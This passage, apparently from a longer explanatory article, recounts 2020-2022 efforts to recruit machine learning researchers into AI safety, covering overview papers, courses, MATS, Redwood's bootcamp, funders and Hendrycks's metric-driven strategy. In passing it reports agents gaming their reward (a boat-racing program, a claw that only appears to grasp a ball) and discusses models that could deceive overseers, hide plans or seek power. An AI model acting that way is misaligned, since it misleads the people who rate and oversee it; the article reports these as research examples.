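# Programs that recruited machine learning researchers into AI safety, 2020 to 2022, and what became of them

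## The audience, the overview papers and the funders

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behavior from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Between 2020 and 2022, a small group of researchers and philanthropic funders tried to recruit people already working in ML to research catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. They wrote overview papers for that audience, ran courses and scholar programs, offered prizes, organized workshops at ML conferences, gave academics free computing power, and founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. Such work is usually called field-building because it aims to increase the number or quality of people in a research field rather than to do the research itself.

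The organizers were most concerned about existential risk, or x-risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They hoped to reach professors, scientists at company laboratories and doctoral students. Some of the programs also included undergraduates and people from other professions, who differed from the intended recruits because they had no ML research to leave.

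### How a topic attracts ML researchers

ML researchers publish mostly at annual conferences rather than in journals. The largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a short paper by a fixed deadline, several anonymous reviewers judge whether it is new, correct and backed by experiments, and most submissions are rejected. Universities and laboratories hire researchers largely on their record of accepted papers. A doctoral student with perhaps five years to build that record has good reason to pick problems that reviewers recognize.

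Workshops, which are usually one-day events alongside the main conference, are easier to get into. Their organizers propose a theme to the conference, issue their own call for papers and find their own reviewers, who accept early or unfinished work more readily. Authors can usually submit the same work to a main conference later, so they lose little by submitting it to a workshop first. A workshop on a young topic also brings together the few people who care about it.

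Benchmarks matter at least as much. A benchmark is a shared task with a score, such as the share of photographs in the ImageNet collection that a program labels correctly. A student who raises the score has a result that any reviewer can check. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that good benchmarks make a research goal concrete and attract many researchers. They treat a problem as more tractable once benchmarks measure it and people are making progress on those benchmarks.

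Doctoral students also tend to work on what their supervisor knows and has grants for, and they need that supervisor's recommendation to get their next job. Few students therefore train in a topic that has no senior researchers. A student who became worried about human extinction from AI in 2020 would have found few benchmarks for the problem, few professors to supervise work on it, and reviewers with no settled way to judge a paper about it.

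### The size of AI safety in 2020

Some people used "AI safety" to mean making existing systems reliable, for example by keeping a self-driving car from misreading a stop sign. The community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, mostly used it to mean alignment, which is making sure that a far more capable future system acts on goals compatible with human ones. That system was usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at or above human level across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Some research fell between these two meanings, studying current systems as stand-ins for future ones.

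In July 2020, a doctoral student tried to count both alignment researchers and academics working on AI, in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. The student counted 94 people who had written on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, since late 2018, and knew 37 of them to work on alignment full-time. The student also estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, or about 2,500 for each known full-time alignment researcher.

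The post's argument, however, was that the small number misleads, because ordinary academics do relevant work without calling it alignment. Its author estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of research on capabilities (making systems more able), CS the part of that work which doubles as short-term safety research, S the share that is short-term safety research outright, and SL the part of short-term safety research that helps with the long-term problem. SL multiplies both terms, so the whole estimate rises and falls with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that C is 90%, CS 10% and S 5%. If a tenth of short-term safety research carries over, the answer is equivalent to about 1,300 academics. If a hundredth does, it is about 130.

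Nobody knew how much to discount adjacent academic work relative to explicit alignment work. The author counted a unit of it as 80% less effective, and was confident that the academic contribution was notable but not at all confident in the numbers. A commenter thought even that was too generous, because people trying to solve some other problem would rarely help with the core of alignment. The dispute affects any count of recruits, because the two sides would disagree about whether a paper on robustness is safety research or ordinary ML.

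*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) cites a Vox article's figure of about 50 full-time technical researchers in 2020, which roughly matches the forum count. McAleese's own estimate for September 2022, built up organization by organization, was about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in governance and other non-technical research. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours has since put the number at a few thousand in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, but that figure includes anyone focused on the most important challenges from AI.

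### Five overview papers

Five long papers from these years set out the risks, or the research problems, for technically minded readers. They were meant to get quite different responses from those readers.

The earliest overview paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, came out in June 2020. Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote it for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, and said that persuading anyone of the risk was not their main goal. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk at length. They thought the likely reasons included computer scientists' habit of not writing about the harms of their work, and the subject's origins in science fiction, which put some academics off. Their report is more than a hundred pages long and covers 29 research directions, sorted by whether one or many people delegate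 a task to one or many AI systems. For each direction, it gives a motivating scenario, existing work to build on, and a discussion of how the research could backfire. Readers were meant to choose a direction and think through its good and bad effects on human survival.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked for something else: a judgment on an argument. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and made it public in April 2021. It breaks the worry into six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

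1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks, make plans, and understand what holding power would allow them to do.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
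5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise gets a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold, and multiplying these gives the probability that all the premises are true. Carlsmith got about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. The product of many premises can be low even when each is more likely than not (six at 60% each also come to about 5%), and a reader who modestly changes a few of the probabilities can end up far from his figure. He called the estimate highly unstable and hoped mainly to make debate more productive. He also set aside what anyone could do about the risk, so an ML researcher convinced by the report would still have needed to find a project elsewhere.

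Projects are what Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, supplied that September. Two of the four authors were at UC Berkeley, one was at Google and one at OpenAI. They expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers and sorted the work into four areas:

- Robustness is the ability to withstand attacks and rare events. One suggestion was to build tests from extreme situations that even humans find hard.
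- Monitoring means detecting hazards, for example with programs that flag unfamiliar inputs or find behavior that an attacker has hidden in a model.
- Alignment, in their usage, means getting systems to represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify. They cite a program that learned to score highly in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.
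- Systemic safety uses ML to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

"ML safety" became the label for this package. Little in it was wholly new, and the paper credits earlier agendas, above all *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from 2016. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, that he and his coauthors had deliberately avoided the term "AGI" and kept existential risk mostly implicit so as not to alienate readers. A reader could work on a problem from the paper without accepting, or even noticing, the argument about extinction.

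*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, from June 2022, named existential risk in its title. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed their vocabulary from safety engineering, where risk depends on how severe and common a hazard is, how exposed people are to it, and how vulnerable they are. They also warned of capabilities externalities, the unintended speeding up of general AI progress by safety research. For example, a researcher might improve a model's ability to notice strange inputs only by making the whole model more capable, with mixed effects on overall safety. They therefore wanted researchers to measure both the safety goal and general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, and to show that the balance between the two had improved. An appendix offered "X-Risk Sheets", which researchers could use to analyze how their own safety papers bear on existential risk.

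Many ML researchers could fairly have complained that earlier writing on misaligned AI mostly used abstract concepts from older AI research, and that the pieces that did discuss deep learning (the training of large neural networks) engaged little with its literature. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) addressed this by restating the argument in terms of a system that learns first from huge amounts of data and then from human ratings of its behavior. Such ratings reward whatever looks good to the rater. In one experiment the paper cites, a simulated claw was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. Ngo and his co-authors argue that more capable systems could exploit human error knowingly, acquire goals that nobody intended, and seek power to pursue them. They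 wanted readers to take this seriously before anyone had cleanly observed it, and they called for research programs aimed at preventing it. They have revised the paper since 2022, so some of the evidence in the current version comes from later models.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was the easiest of the five papers to act on for a researcher with a conference deadline and no prior worry about extinction. This also makes its influence harder to measure, because a researcher who already studied adversarial attacks could cite it without changing their work.

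### The funders

The money came from a few funders. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety in this period. Its money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The FTX Future Fund gave away the FTX cryptocurrency exchange's money from early 2022 until the exchange collapsed that November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directed grants mostly from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made many small grants to individuals.

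*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a 2022 profile by 80,000 Hours, estimates that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, compared with billions on advancing AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith while he wrote his report, and it also supported Hendrycks through a fellowship. Hendrycks had another fellowship from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research.

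### Hearing the argument, writing a paper, changing career

Claims that a program "reached" or "recruited" ML researchers can refer to three quite different outcomes.

Many researchers already agreed with the argument before any of these programs existed. Critch and Krueger quote a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS the year before, in which 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimizing the risks of AI and only 12% wanted less. The question covered AI risks in general, not extinction alone. Yet four years later the field had only a few dozen full-time people. According to the July 2020 forum post, the eminent AI researchers who supported safety work also often gave only verbal approval.

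A researcher may also change topic for one paper, to submit to a workshop or compete for a prize. This is real work, and organizers can count the submissions, but they cannot tell from the count whether the author would have written much the same paper anyway and sent it somewhere else. A counterfactual recruit is someone who would not have done safety work without the program.

Changing career is the rarest outcome and the slowest to show. A doctoral student might build a thesis around safety, or a professor might turn a whole group toward it and then supervise students in it for decades. Estimates of the field's size come closest to capturing such people. McAleese counted full-time equivalents, so two people working 20 hours a week count as one researcher, but such a total doesn't show where each person came from or what brought them in.

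## The first courses, fellowships and calls for proposals, 2020 to early 2022

In 2020, people who accepted the argument about AI risk had no obvious next step. Many spent months or years reading blog posts alone, trying to work out who was doing what and why it mattered. Over the next two years, effective altruists in Cambridge, Stanford and Berkeley set up a reading course, a mentoring program and a programming bootcamp for them, and two funders offered money to doctoral students and researchers.

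The oldest of these efforts was Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students in AI, which began in 2018 and supported Hendrycks. Students with their own stipends can choose topics their supervisors have no grants for, though this does not fix the shortage of supervisors and reviewers.

### AGI Safety Fundamentals

In November 2020, an organizer at EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group in England, talked with Richard Ngo about the local AI safety discussion group. The group discussed one paper or blog post at a time. Newcomers who lacked the background often didn't come back, experienced members learned little, and the quality of a meeting depended on who turned up. Ngo, who later led the 2022 paper on alignment and deep learning, offered to put together a curriculum.

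The first round ran from January to March 2021 and admitted ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world. Ngo and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, each led five of them through seven weeks of discussion, partly to train them to lead their own groups. Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and EA Cambridge opened applications for a second round in late May. The main organizer expected about 50 applications and got about 260 (the published counts are 258 and 268), perhaps because many people were at home under lockdown. EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, five of whom took two groups each.

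The organizers ranked participants and facilitators by knowledge of AI safety, ML skills and career stage. They divided the participants into batches of fifteen by rank and added three facilitators of similar rank to each batch. An algorithm then split each batch into three groups of five participants and one facilitator who could all meet at the same time.

In mid-July, Ngo gave a talk introducing ML to participants with little or no background in it. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and discussed the reading over Zoom for an hour and a half. Groups interested in governance switched to separate readings for the last three weeks. AI safety researchers gave five talks, which drew about 30 people each. Participants could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on their own project and discuss it with others at the end.

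EA Cambridge ran the course cheaply. It used the free version of an app to pair participants for conversations, because the full version cost $479 a month. It sent applicants a free book, and for the third round, in early 2022, it offered each facilitator an optional £800. That round had separate tracks for technical alignment and governance.

About 120 participants (71%) came to at least three quarters of the discussions in 2021, and 83 filled in the survey at the end. Respondents rated their facilitators 8.4 out of ten on average, the discussions 7.8 and the readings 7.5. The projects averaged 6.6, and most of the low scores came from people who hadn't completed a project. The written exercises scored lowest, at 5.7, because facilitators rarely brought them up and participants saw little reason to do them.

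Many participants valued the weekly meeting because it made them do the reading. Some said it helped to be among people who didn't treat the subject as science fiction. A few found the readings too philosophical and wanted more about current ML, a complaint similar to the one Ngo later tried to answer in a paper. Several central ideas still confused people at the end, including mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that pursue their own goal, which may not be the one their developers trained them to pursue.

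After the course, 42% of respondents were more concerned about AI risk than before, 49% reported no change, and 5% were less concerned.

The organizers also asked respondents how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety, and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose from 57.5% to 68%. The organizers asked both questions at the end because applicants might have exaggerated their commitment to get in. But people misremember their earlier views, and the half of participants who didn't answer may well have got less out of the course.

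If all 83 respondents gave accurate probabilities, about 56 of them would have gone into AI safety with the course and 48 without it. The course would then have been responsible for only eight or nine of those careers. Fifteen facilitators estimated that, on average, 1.5 people in each group were at least 80% likely to pursue such a career. One participant, who had considered the field for five years, became more certain that it was the wrong career for them.

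The organizers published a long list of their mistakes. The most basic was having one person run most of the course without a proper team. The application form asked vague, open-ended questions, which some people answered at length and others in a single sentence, and the organizers thought they had probably rejected good candidates who wrote briefly. Their scheduling software showed applicants in India only one hour of the day instead of 24. They didn't explain the projects properly until around the sixth week, and they held a talk on how research leads to impact near the end of the project period. Some groups did well, but others shrank to almost nobody, and the organizers thought they should have moved the remaining members to other groups sooner.

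### A call for proposals and a second fellowship

Late in 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects that work with deep learning. In a draft of the call, Open Philanthropy (2021) offered up to $750,000 per proposal for up to two years of work, with a deadline of December 1. The final sum and date may have been different. Anyone could apply, whether at a university, in a company or independently, as long as the project fitted one of the call's research directions. Open Philanthropy did not plan to renew the grants, but it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones.

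Unlike a place on a reading course, the grant gave professors money to pay students and buy computing time without changing jobs or joining a new community. Established researchers also had a practical reason to read the call, since writing grant proposals was already part of their job. But a two-year grant covers less than half of a typical American doctorate, so a professor who used it to hire a student would need other funding to keep the student on the topic.

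The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced doctoral fellowships the same year. It named them after Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose donation paid for them. The fellowships were for work on AI existential safety and had that phrase in their title, so applicants had to be comfortable with a term that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* mostly avoids.

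### The ML Alignment Theory Scholars program

In late 2021, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group at Stanford University, started the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS) as a trial with one mentor, Hubinger. Reading courses can explain a research problem but give people little practice in working on one, and SERI tried to provide that practice through mentors.

The trial lasted six weeks. As the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* explains, each participant finished by choosing an earlier piece of research from Hubinger's list, usually an Alignment Forum post, and writing a clearer and longer account of it. The initiative expected to publish 10 to 15 of these in December, which suggests about that many participants. Hubinger then used the posts to decide who would go on to do original research with a mentor.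 This tested the ability to understand and explain existing work far more than the ability to come up with something new.

The second round, in the summer of 2022, was much larger. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) sets out three stages:

1. For four weeks, participants spent about ten hours a week reading and discussing one research agenda.
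2. For two weeks, they tried out a research project with a mentor, so that both could see whether they worked well together.
3. Those who did well moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research, with housing and an office.

Participants got $6,000 for completing the first two stages and $16,000 at the end of the third. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports 31 fellows and seven mentors, from organizations including OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on alignment. If all 31 finished, their stipends alone totaled $682,000.

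Mentors' time was the main limit on how many people the program could admit. Each mentor wrote their own selection questions, and the organizers would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. They believed that many capable people were staying out of alignment research for ordinary reasons, such as having no contacts, no colleagues to talk to or no financial security. They designed most of the program around these obstacles, with a stipend for financial security and shared housing and office space to reduce isolation.

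The diagnosis fits a recent graduate better than an established ML researcher, who already has colleagues and a salary and would have to give up a summer of their own research to be mentored. The organizers' ideal applicant had some experience of technical research, in ML or another subject such as physics or neuroscience, knew as much about alignment as someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, and strongly wanted a career in alignment. So MATS was a natural next step for people who had taken the Cambridge course.

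The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) had no money of its own to give participants. The Long-Term Future Fund offered to pay the stipends of $6,000 and $16,000, according to SERI. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $195,000 for MATS when it was a two-month program for students. It supported the third round through a different organization, recommending another $1,538,000.

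### Redwood's bootcamp

Redwood Research, an alignment research nonprofit in Berkeley, saw a different shortage: many people who worried about AI risk could not build or train AI systems. In January 2022 it held the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) with Lightcone Infrastructure, which provides offices and websites for the same community.

Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021) invited applications from students, young professionals and people already working on alignment who wanted to brush up on ML. The organizers expected to take about 20 "technically talented effective altruists" and promised to pay for their travel, housing and food. Twenty-eight people took part. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy.

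Participants learned by rebuilding well-known systems piece by piece. They worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, in addition to lectures and reading.

- In the first week they built ResNet, a network that recognizes images, and a simplified copy of parts of PyTorch, a popular software library for ML. The copy included backpropagation, the method for working out how each number inside a network should change to reduce its errors.
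- The second week was about language models. Participants rebuilt BERT and GPT-2, two earlier models from Google and OpenAI, and trained them further on new tasks.
- The third week covered ways to split the training of a large model across many processors, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.
- An optional fourth week was for projects and conversations with alignment researchers.

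Some participants were surprised by how little of the main curriculum was about alignment. The organizers respond in Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* that alignment research on ML systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well learn them first. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, was a partial exception and came up throughout.

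Redwood hired three participants and three of the teaching assistants. A fourth participant turned down Redwood's offer and took an effective altruism job outside alignment. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work immediately, which left about nine who could. Four offers is a high rate if they all went to people in that group. It is unclear how much the three weeks of training contributed. Redwood had chosen the participants from a much larger pool of applicants and then watched them program for most of a month, which would be a good way to pick employees even if the training taught them nothing.

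Redwood taught ML to people who already cared about safety, whereas the overview papers had presented safety problems to people who knew ML. Redwood's selection process strongly favored applicants who wanted to work on alignment or in another part of effective altruism. It planned a second bootcamp for August 2022 with about 40 places, split roughly evenly between students and professionals.

### Whom the programs reached

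The three training programs mostly reached students and career changers who were already interested in AI safety. The clearest evidence for AGI Safety Fundamentals is that, before the course began, respondents gave themselves on average a 57.5% chance of a career in the field. Their median age was 24. EA Cambridge had advertised the course on AI safety mailing lists and through effective altruism groups, where few ML professors would have seen it.

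The organizers did not publish a breakdown of participants by ML experience, but they roughly sorted the facilitators by it. Eleven were at the level of a computer science undergraduate, thirteen had ML skills but no doctorate, three were in the category for ML doctorates, and one was an ML professional. Only four of the 28 facilitators were in the last two categories, so it is unlikely that many participants had that much experience.

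Detailed figures for MATS start with the fourth round, in 2023, by which time the program had grown and might have drawn more senior people than the early rounds did. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 23% of the 60 scholars had a doctorate or were studying for one. That covers every subject, and at least one of them was writing a thesis in pure mathematics. Education is an imperfect guide, because some people do ML research in companies without a doctorate, and one scholar said they would otherwise have been supporting research on AI capabilities. But half the scholars said they might otherwise have spent the summer on independent research, and 46% on improving their skills on their own, which few people with a settled research job could do. The organizers wanted to reach more experienced researchers, but when recruiting for that round they had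 put more of their advertising into AI safety student groups.

Committed people are likely to use what a program teaches them. Of the 72 alumni of the first four rounds who answered a survey by MATS (2024), 78% were working on alignment. But committed people are also the most likely to find a way into the field without the program. A professor of computer vision with no interest in AI risk would have been far less likely to change direction, but if one did, the program would almost certainly have been the cause.

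The fellowships and the call for proposals belong in a different group because they were open to ML researchers. The fellowships funded doctoral students in ML, and Open Philanthropy's call was open to established scientists, including those who had never heard of effective altruism. But eligibility doesn't show who applied or whether the money changed what they worked on. Distinguishing new recruits from existing safety researchers would require comparing what the fellows and grantees published before and after they were funded.

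The organizers in Cambridge knew that they were not reaching senior people. At the end of 2021 they listed outreach to ML experts as remaining work, and were unsure whether or how anyone should attempt it. But when they asked participants what further support would help, some suggested getting more professors interested in AI safety and writing something about the risks that participants could send to experienced ML researchers.

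## The case for recruiting through the ML field's own institutions, 2021 to 2022

The Cambridge organizers were unsure whether anyone should try to recruit ML experts, but Dan Hendrycks, who was finishing a doctorate at UC Berkeley, thought over a third of the ML research community should work on safety problems. He wrote this in comments on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for the Alignment Newsletter, adding that people should take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants.

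Hendrycks developed the argument in 2022 in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts written with Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave to work with him. Hendrycks had chosen AI, to reduce existential risk, over a career in trading to earn money to donate. He had then published at the same conferences as other ML researchers. Much of the series explains the ML field to effective altruists who knew it only from outside.

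### A third of the field

Hendrycks went through the 2021 NeurIPS papers by hand and judged about 2% of them to be related to safety. He and Woodside wanted more than 30%. Another reader might have counted twice or half as many, but safety's share would still have had to grow many times over to reach that goal.

Hendrycks thought it would take thousands of researchers to address all the problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, far more than effective altruism could supply. He also expected systems to become reliable through many small improvements, which a few dedicated people could not produce alone. And he thought a larger community would make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more willing to use them.

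The posts also give a reason to recruit early. New techniques in ML regularly make older ones obsolete, and little of what a safety researcher could have invented in the late 2000s would still have been useful in 2022. But if more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been more professors in 2022 to train students in it. Datasets also tend to outlast the methods tested on them.

Hendrycks and Woodside's own figures complicate the target of a third. They looked at 26,381 researchers who had led at least one paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020. The top 1%, about 260 people, received 35.5% of the citations to papers that these researchers had led. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that most researchers have almost no influence on the field. If they were right, a few hundred well-chosen recruits could matter more than thousands of typical ones.

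They wanted the leading researchers too, including those in China, but didn't think money alone would attract them. Many of these researchers had stayed at universities when companies would have paid them more, and they tended to choose problems that interested them. Those who did switch to safety would not necessarily excel at it. The posts point out that many leading figures in older kinds of ML never became leaders in deep learning. This favors safety problems that resemble what the recruits already do, such as recognizing unusual images, over problems that require them to start again.

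### Problems with a score

The central claim of *Pragmatic AI Safety* is that the ML community is very good at improving anything it can measure. A shared score makes it possible to see improvements that would otherwise be too small to notice. Hendrycks and Woodside contrast this with earlier work in computer vision, when many able people spent years treating vision as a problem in applied mathematics. They made much less progress than later researchers who trained networks on large collections of images and kept whatever worked.

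Much of the existing research on alignment had no such scores. Researchers were still working out which questions to ask, often about systems that did not exist, and had few ways to tell whether they were making progress. That may suit a small group whose members talk constantly, but it gives a newcomer at another university little to do. By one estimate, a typical doctoral student at a leading American university leads about two papers at top conferences in five or six years, and so can't easily spend two of those years defining the problem.

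To recruit machine learning researchers, someone had to break safety into smaller problems they could start on immediately. Funders could then pay for the work, organizers could hold workshops and offer prizes, and researchers could build a reputation by doing it well. Hendrycks wrote that he would try to win over the community with "interesting problems" rather than philosophical arguments about alignment. He wanted to start with risks that already existed, because researchers who ignored those would be even less likely to act on unfamiliar ones.

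Hendrycks also wanted safety researchers to work in the areas where most ML researchers worked. The safety community had put much of its effort into reinforcement learning, because systems that pursue goals over many steps seemed most likely to become dangerous. Most ML researchers, though, studied text or images and never used reinforcement learning tools. Hendrycks agreed that an existential catastrophe would probably involve systems that make competent plans, but he thought researchers could often study the relevant weaknesses better outside the simple simulated worlds used in reinforcement learning.

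Anomaly detection, the problem of noticing unfamiliar inputs, shows how this was supposed to work. A researcher trains a program on certain kinds of images, then measures how well it can tell them apart from kinds it has never seen. Most ML researchers would recognize this as a normal project. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect it to much larger dangers. They argue that a good detector could alert operators before a system enters a hazardous state, trigger a safe shutdown, reveal that someone is using a model for weapons research, and perhaps one day help catch a model that is deceiving people.

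Classifying photographs is far removed from detecting deception by an AI system. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers shouldn't have to show a direct link between their paper and a particular disaster. Accidents in complicated systems usually have many causes, including rushed schedules, ignored alarms and managers who don't care about safety, and research can improve these conditions without fixing any specific failure. This is standard thinking in safety engineering, but it makes the case for a given project hard to refute, since almost any paper on reliability might slightly improve the field's culture. Hendrycks and Woodside warn that research with only an indirect connection to existential risk needs closer scrutiny.

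### The condition about capabilities

Hendrycks and Woodside added the condition that research done in the name of safety should not speed up general progress in AI. A small team might be able to judge case by case when some acceleration was worth it, but nobody could rely on that judgment from thousands of researchers, many of whom had never thought about existential risk. Hendrycks therefore wanted researchers to measure general ability as well as safety.

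He and Woodside illustrate the idea with a graph. Each point is a method for training an image classifier, plotted by its accuracy on ImageNet and its success at detecting anomalies. The points roughly follow a rising line, so a method makes progress on safety in particular only if it detects anomalies better than its accuracy would predict.

The graph also suggests that better classifiers would not be enough. If the line continued to perfect accuracy on ImageNet, anomaly detection would reach only about 88%. This score is the chance that a program rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would get 50%.

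The condition led the authors to narrow some popular goals. Making a model truthful, for example, combines three things:

- Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world.
- Calibration means being confident to the right degree, so that claims made with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time.
- Honesty means reporting what the model internally represents as true.

Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Woodside recommended working on the other two. They admitted that even research on honesty could have side effects, because a good lie detector might uncover knowledge that makes a model more useful.

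They were also wary of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. People prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them often makes it more capable in general. They suggested teaching models about more basic human values, such as wellbeing and fairness, instead of preferences about how to do a task. Adversarial robustness met the condition easily, since almost none of the papers on it had made models more accurate on ordinary inputs.

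Companies have less reason to pay for safety research that doesn't also improve general capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside, for instance, proposed training models to avoid acquiring more power than they need, and acknowledged that this could make the models less valuable commercially and especially in war. That strengthens the case for recruiting academics, who can work on a problem even if solving it makes a product worse. But it is hard to check whether research improves general capabilities. A paper might leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still help someone build a system that plans better, and few researchers would test for every ability that matters.

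### How openly to discuss extinction

When Hendrycks and his coauthors had to refer to existential risk in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, they sometimes wrote "permanent catastrophe." He believed that research tied exclusively to AGI was a nonstarter for most academics and many people in industry. According to *Pragmatic AI Safety*, earlier periods of inflated promises had made researchers reluctant to discuss AGI, and many dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction. The word "safety" was becoming more acceptable because people associated it with reliability. This account relied mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience, since the authors knew of no recent survey.

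Hendrycks told the newsletter's readers that each problem in the paper had a second, mostly unstated motivation. Adversarial robustness usually concerns attackers who make tiny changes to an image so that a program misclassifies it. He cared about it partly because a powerful AI system might look for similar weaknesses in the program scoring its behavior. He wanted honest models because a dishonest one could hide its plans until humans could no longer stop it. He wrote that he would have enjoyed discussing the connections between anomaly detection and existential risk at length, but he left them out.

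In *ARCHES*, by contrast, Andrew Critch named existential risk explicitly instead of using a vaguer term such as "AI safety." He later explained that he did so because he didn't think the risk was a distant concern that people could put off.

Hendrycks changed course within a year. He and Mazeika published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* in June 2022. According to an announcement of the paper, AGI was becoming a more normal subject in mainstream ML, which made careful discussion of existential risk more feasible. They hoped to make it more normal still. They listed dangers such as AI-designed weapons, systems that seek power, and humanity becoming too dependent on machines to govern itself.

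Even so, they introduced the subject gently. They described existential risk from AI as often thought to be unlikely, with some estimates in the single digits over the next century, and compared preparing for it to preparing for a pandemic. Readers only had to accept that unlikely disasters deserve some attention. People who thought a catastrophe probable would have said this considerably understated the risk.

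Whether the earlier paper misled people is a fair question. Its technical claims don't depend on existential risk. For example, the reasons a self-driving car should cope with unusual roads are clear even to someone who doesn't fear extinction. Hendrycks also explained his choice publicly, but in a newsletter for people interested in alignment, which the researchers he hoped to recruit were less likely to see. Some of them might have felt manipulated if they had found it later.

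There is also a practical drawback. A student who takes up anomaly detection because of the paper may find that a slightly different version of the problem is easier to publish on. If the student has heard only about self-driving cars, they have no reason to ask whether the new version still matters, which they could judge if they knew why Hendrycks cared about the problem.

### Would recruits do anything new?

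The easiest way to count a third of ML researchers as working on safety would be to broaden the definition, since people who already studied robustness could relabel their experiments. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* includes adversarial robustness among its safety problems, which its appendix rates for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Adversarial robustness gets the lowest rating for neglectedness, reserved for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Helping people work out what their values should be gets the highest rating for neglectedness and the lowest for tractability.

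The authors thought newcomers might still do more good on a popular problem that was ready for them than on one where everybody was stuck. They also noted that a popular problem can have neglected parts, such as defending against unforeseen kinds of attack. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the problems best suited to recruiting are also the ones where a new paper is the weakest evidence that someone was recruited.

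Hendrycks and Woodside expected research to drift from its original purpose if the researchers didn't share it. They wanted researchers and grantmakers who cared about existential risk to maintain the field and keep it relevant. Mass recruitment would therefore still depend on a small core of committed people to oversee a community many times their size.

The X-Risk Sheets were another partial remedy. One critic found the explanation on a forecasting paper's sheet unconvincing. A defender replied that if there had been no sheet, the researchers could have told funders the paper was relevant to safety without writing down anything a critic could dispute. On this view, a bad argument on a sheet is more useful than a vague one in conversation, but the sheets only help if someone reads them and objects.

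Careless newcomers could also do harm. Hendrycks and Woodside include in a list of criticisms, without necessarily accepting it, the concern that researchers who know little about ethics might try to build moral decision-making into AI and produce poor but influential work. This problem is more serious in a new area because there are few experts to review the first papers.

### Dangers that are hard to measure

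A commenter on *Pragmatic AI Safety* thought the approach came close to reducing AI safety to finding good metrics for safe behavior, and that it seemed to imply ML researchers could make significant progress without really changing what they did. The commenter also defended theory, arguing that researchers had often used it to predict failures before anyone saw them in a real system.

Someone replying on behalf of the series argued that mathematical theory had contributed little to progress in deep learning, so there was little reason to expect it to produce usable safety methods. The respondent conceded that if gradual engineering could never make AI safe, people should work on theory despite its poor record, but did not accept that premise. The commenter answered that plenty of people already did engineering, and that theory would benefit from some of their experience.

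The disagreement turns on what sort of failure people should expect. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines," using the formula
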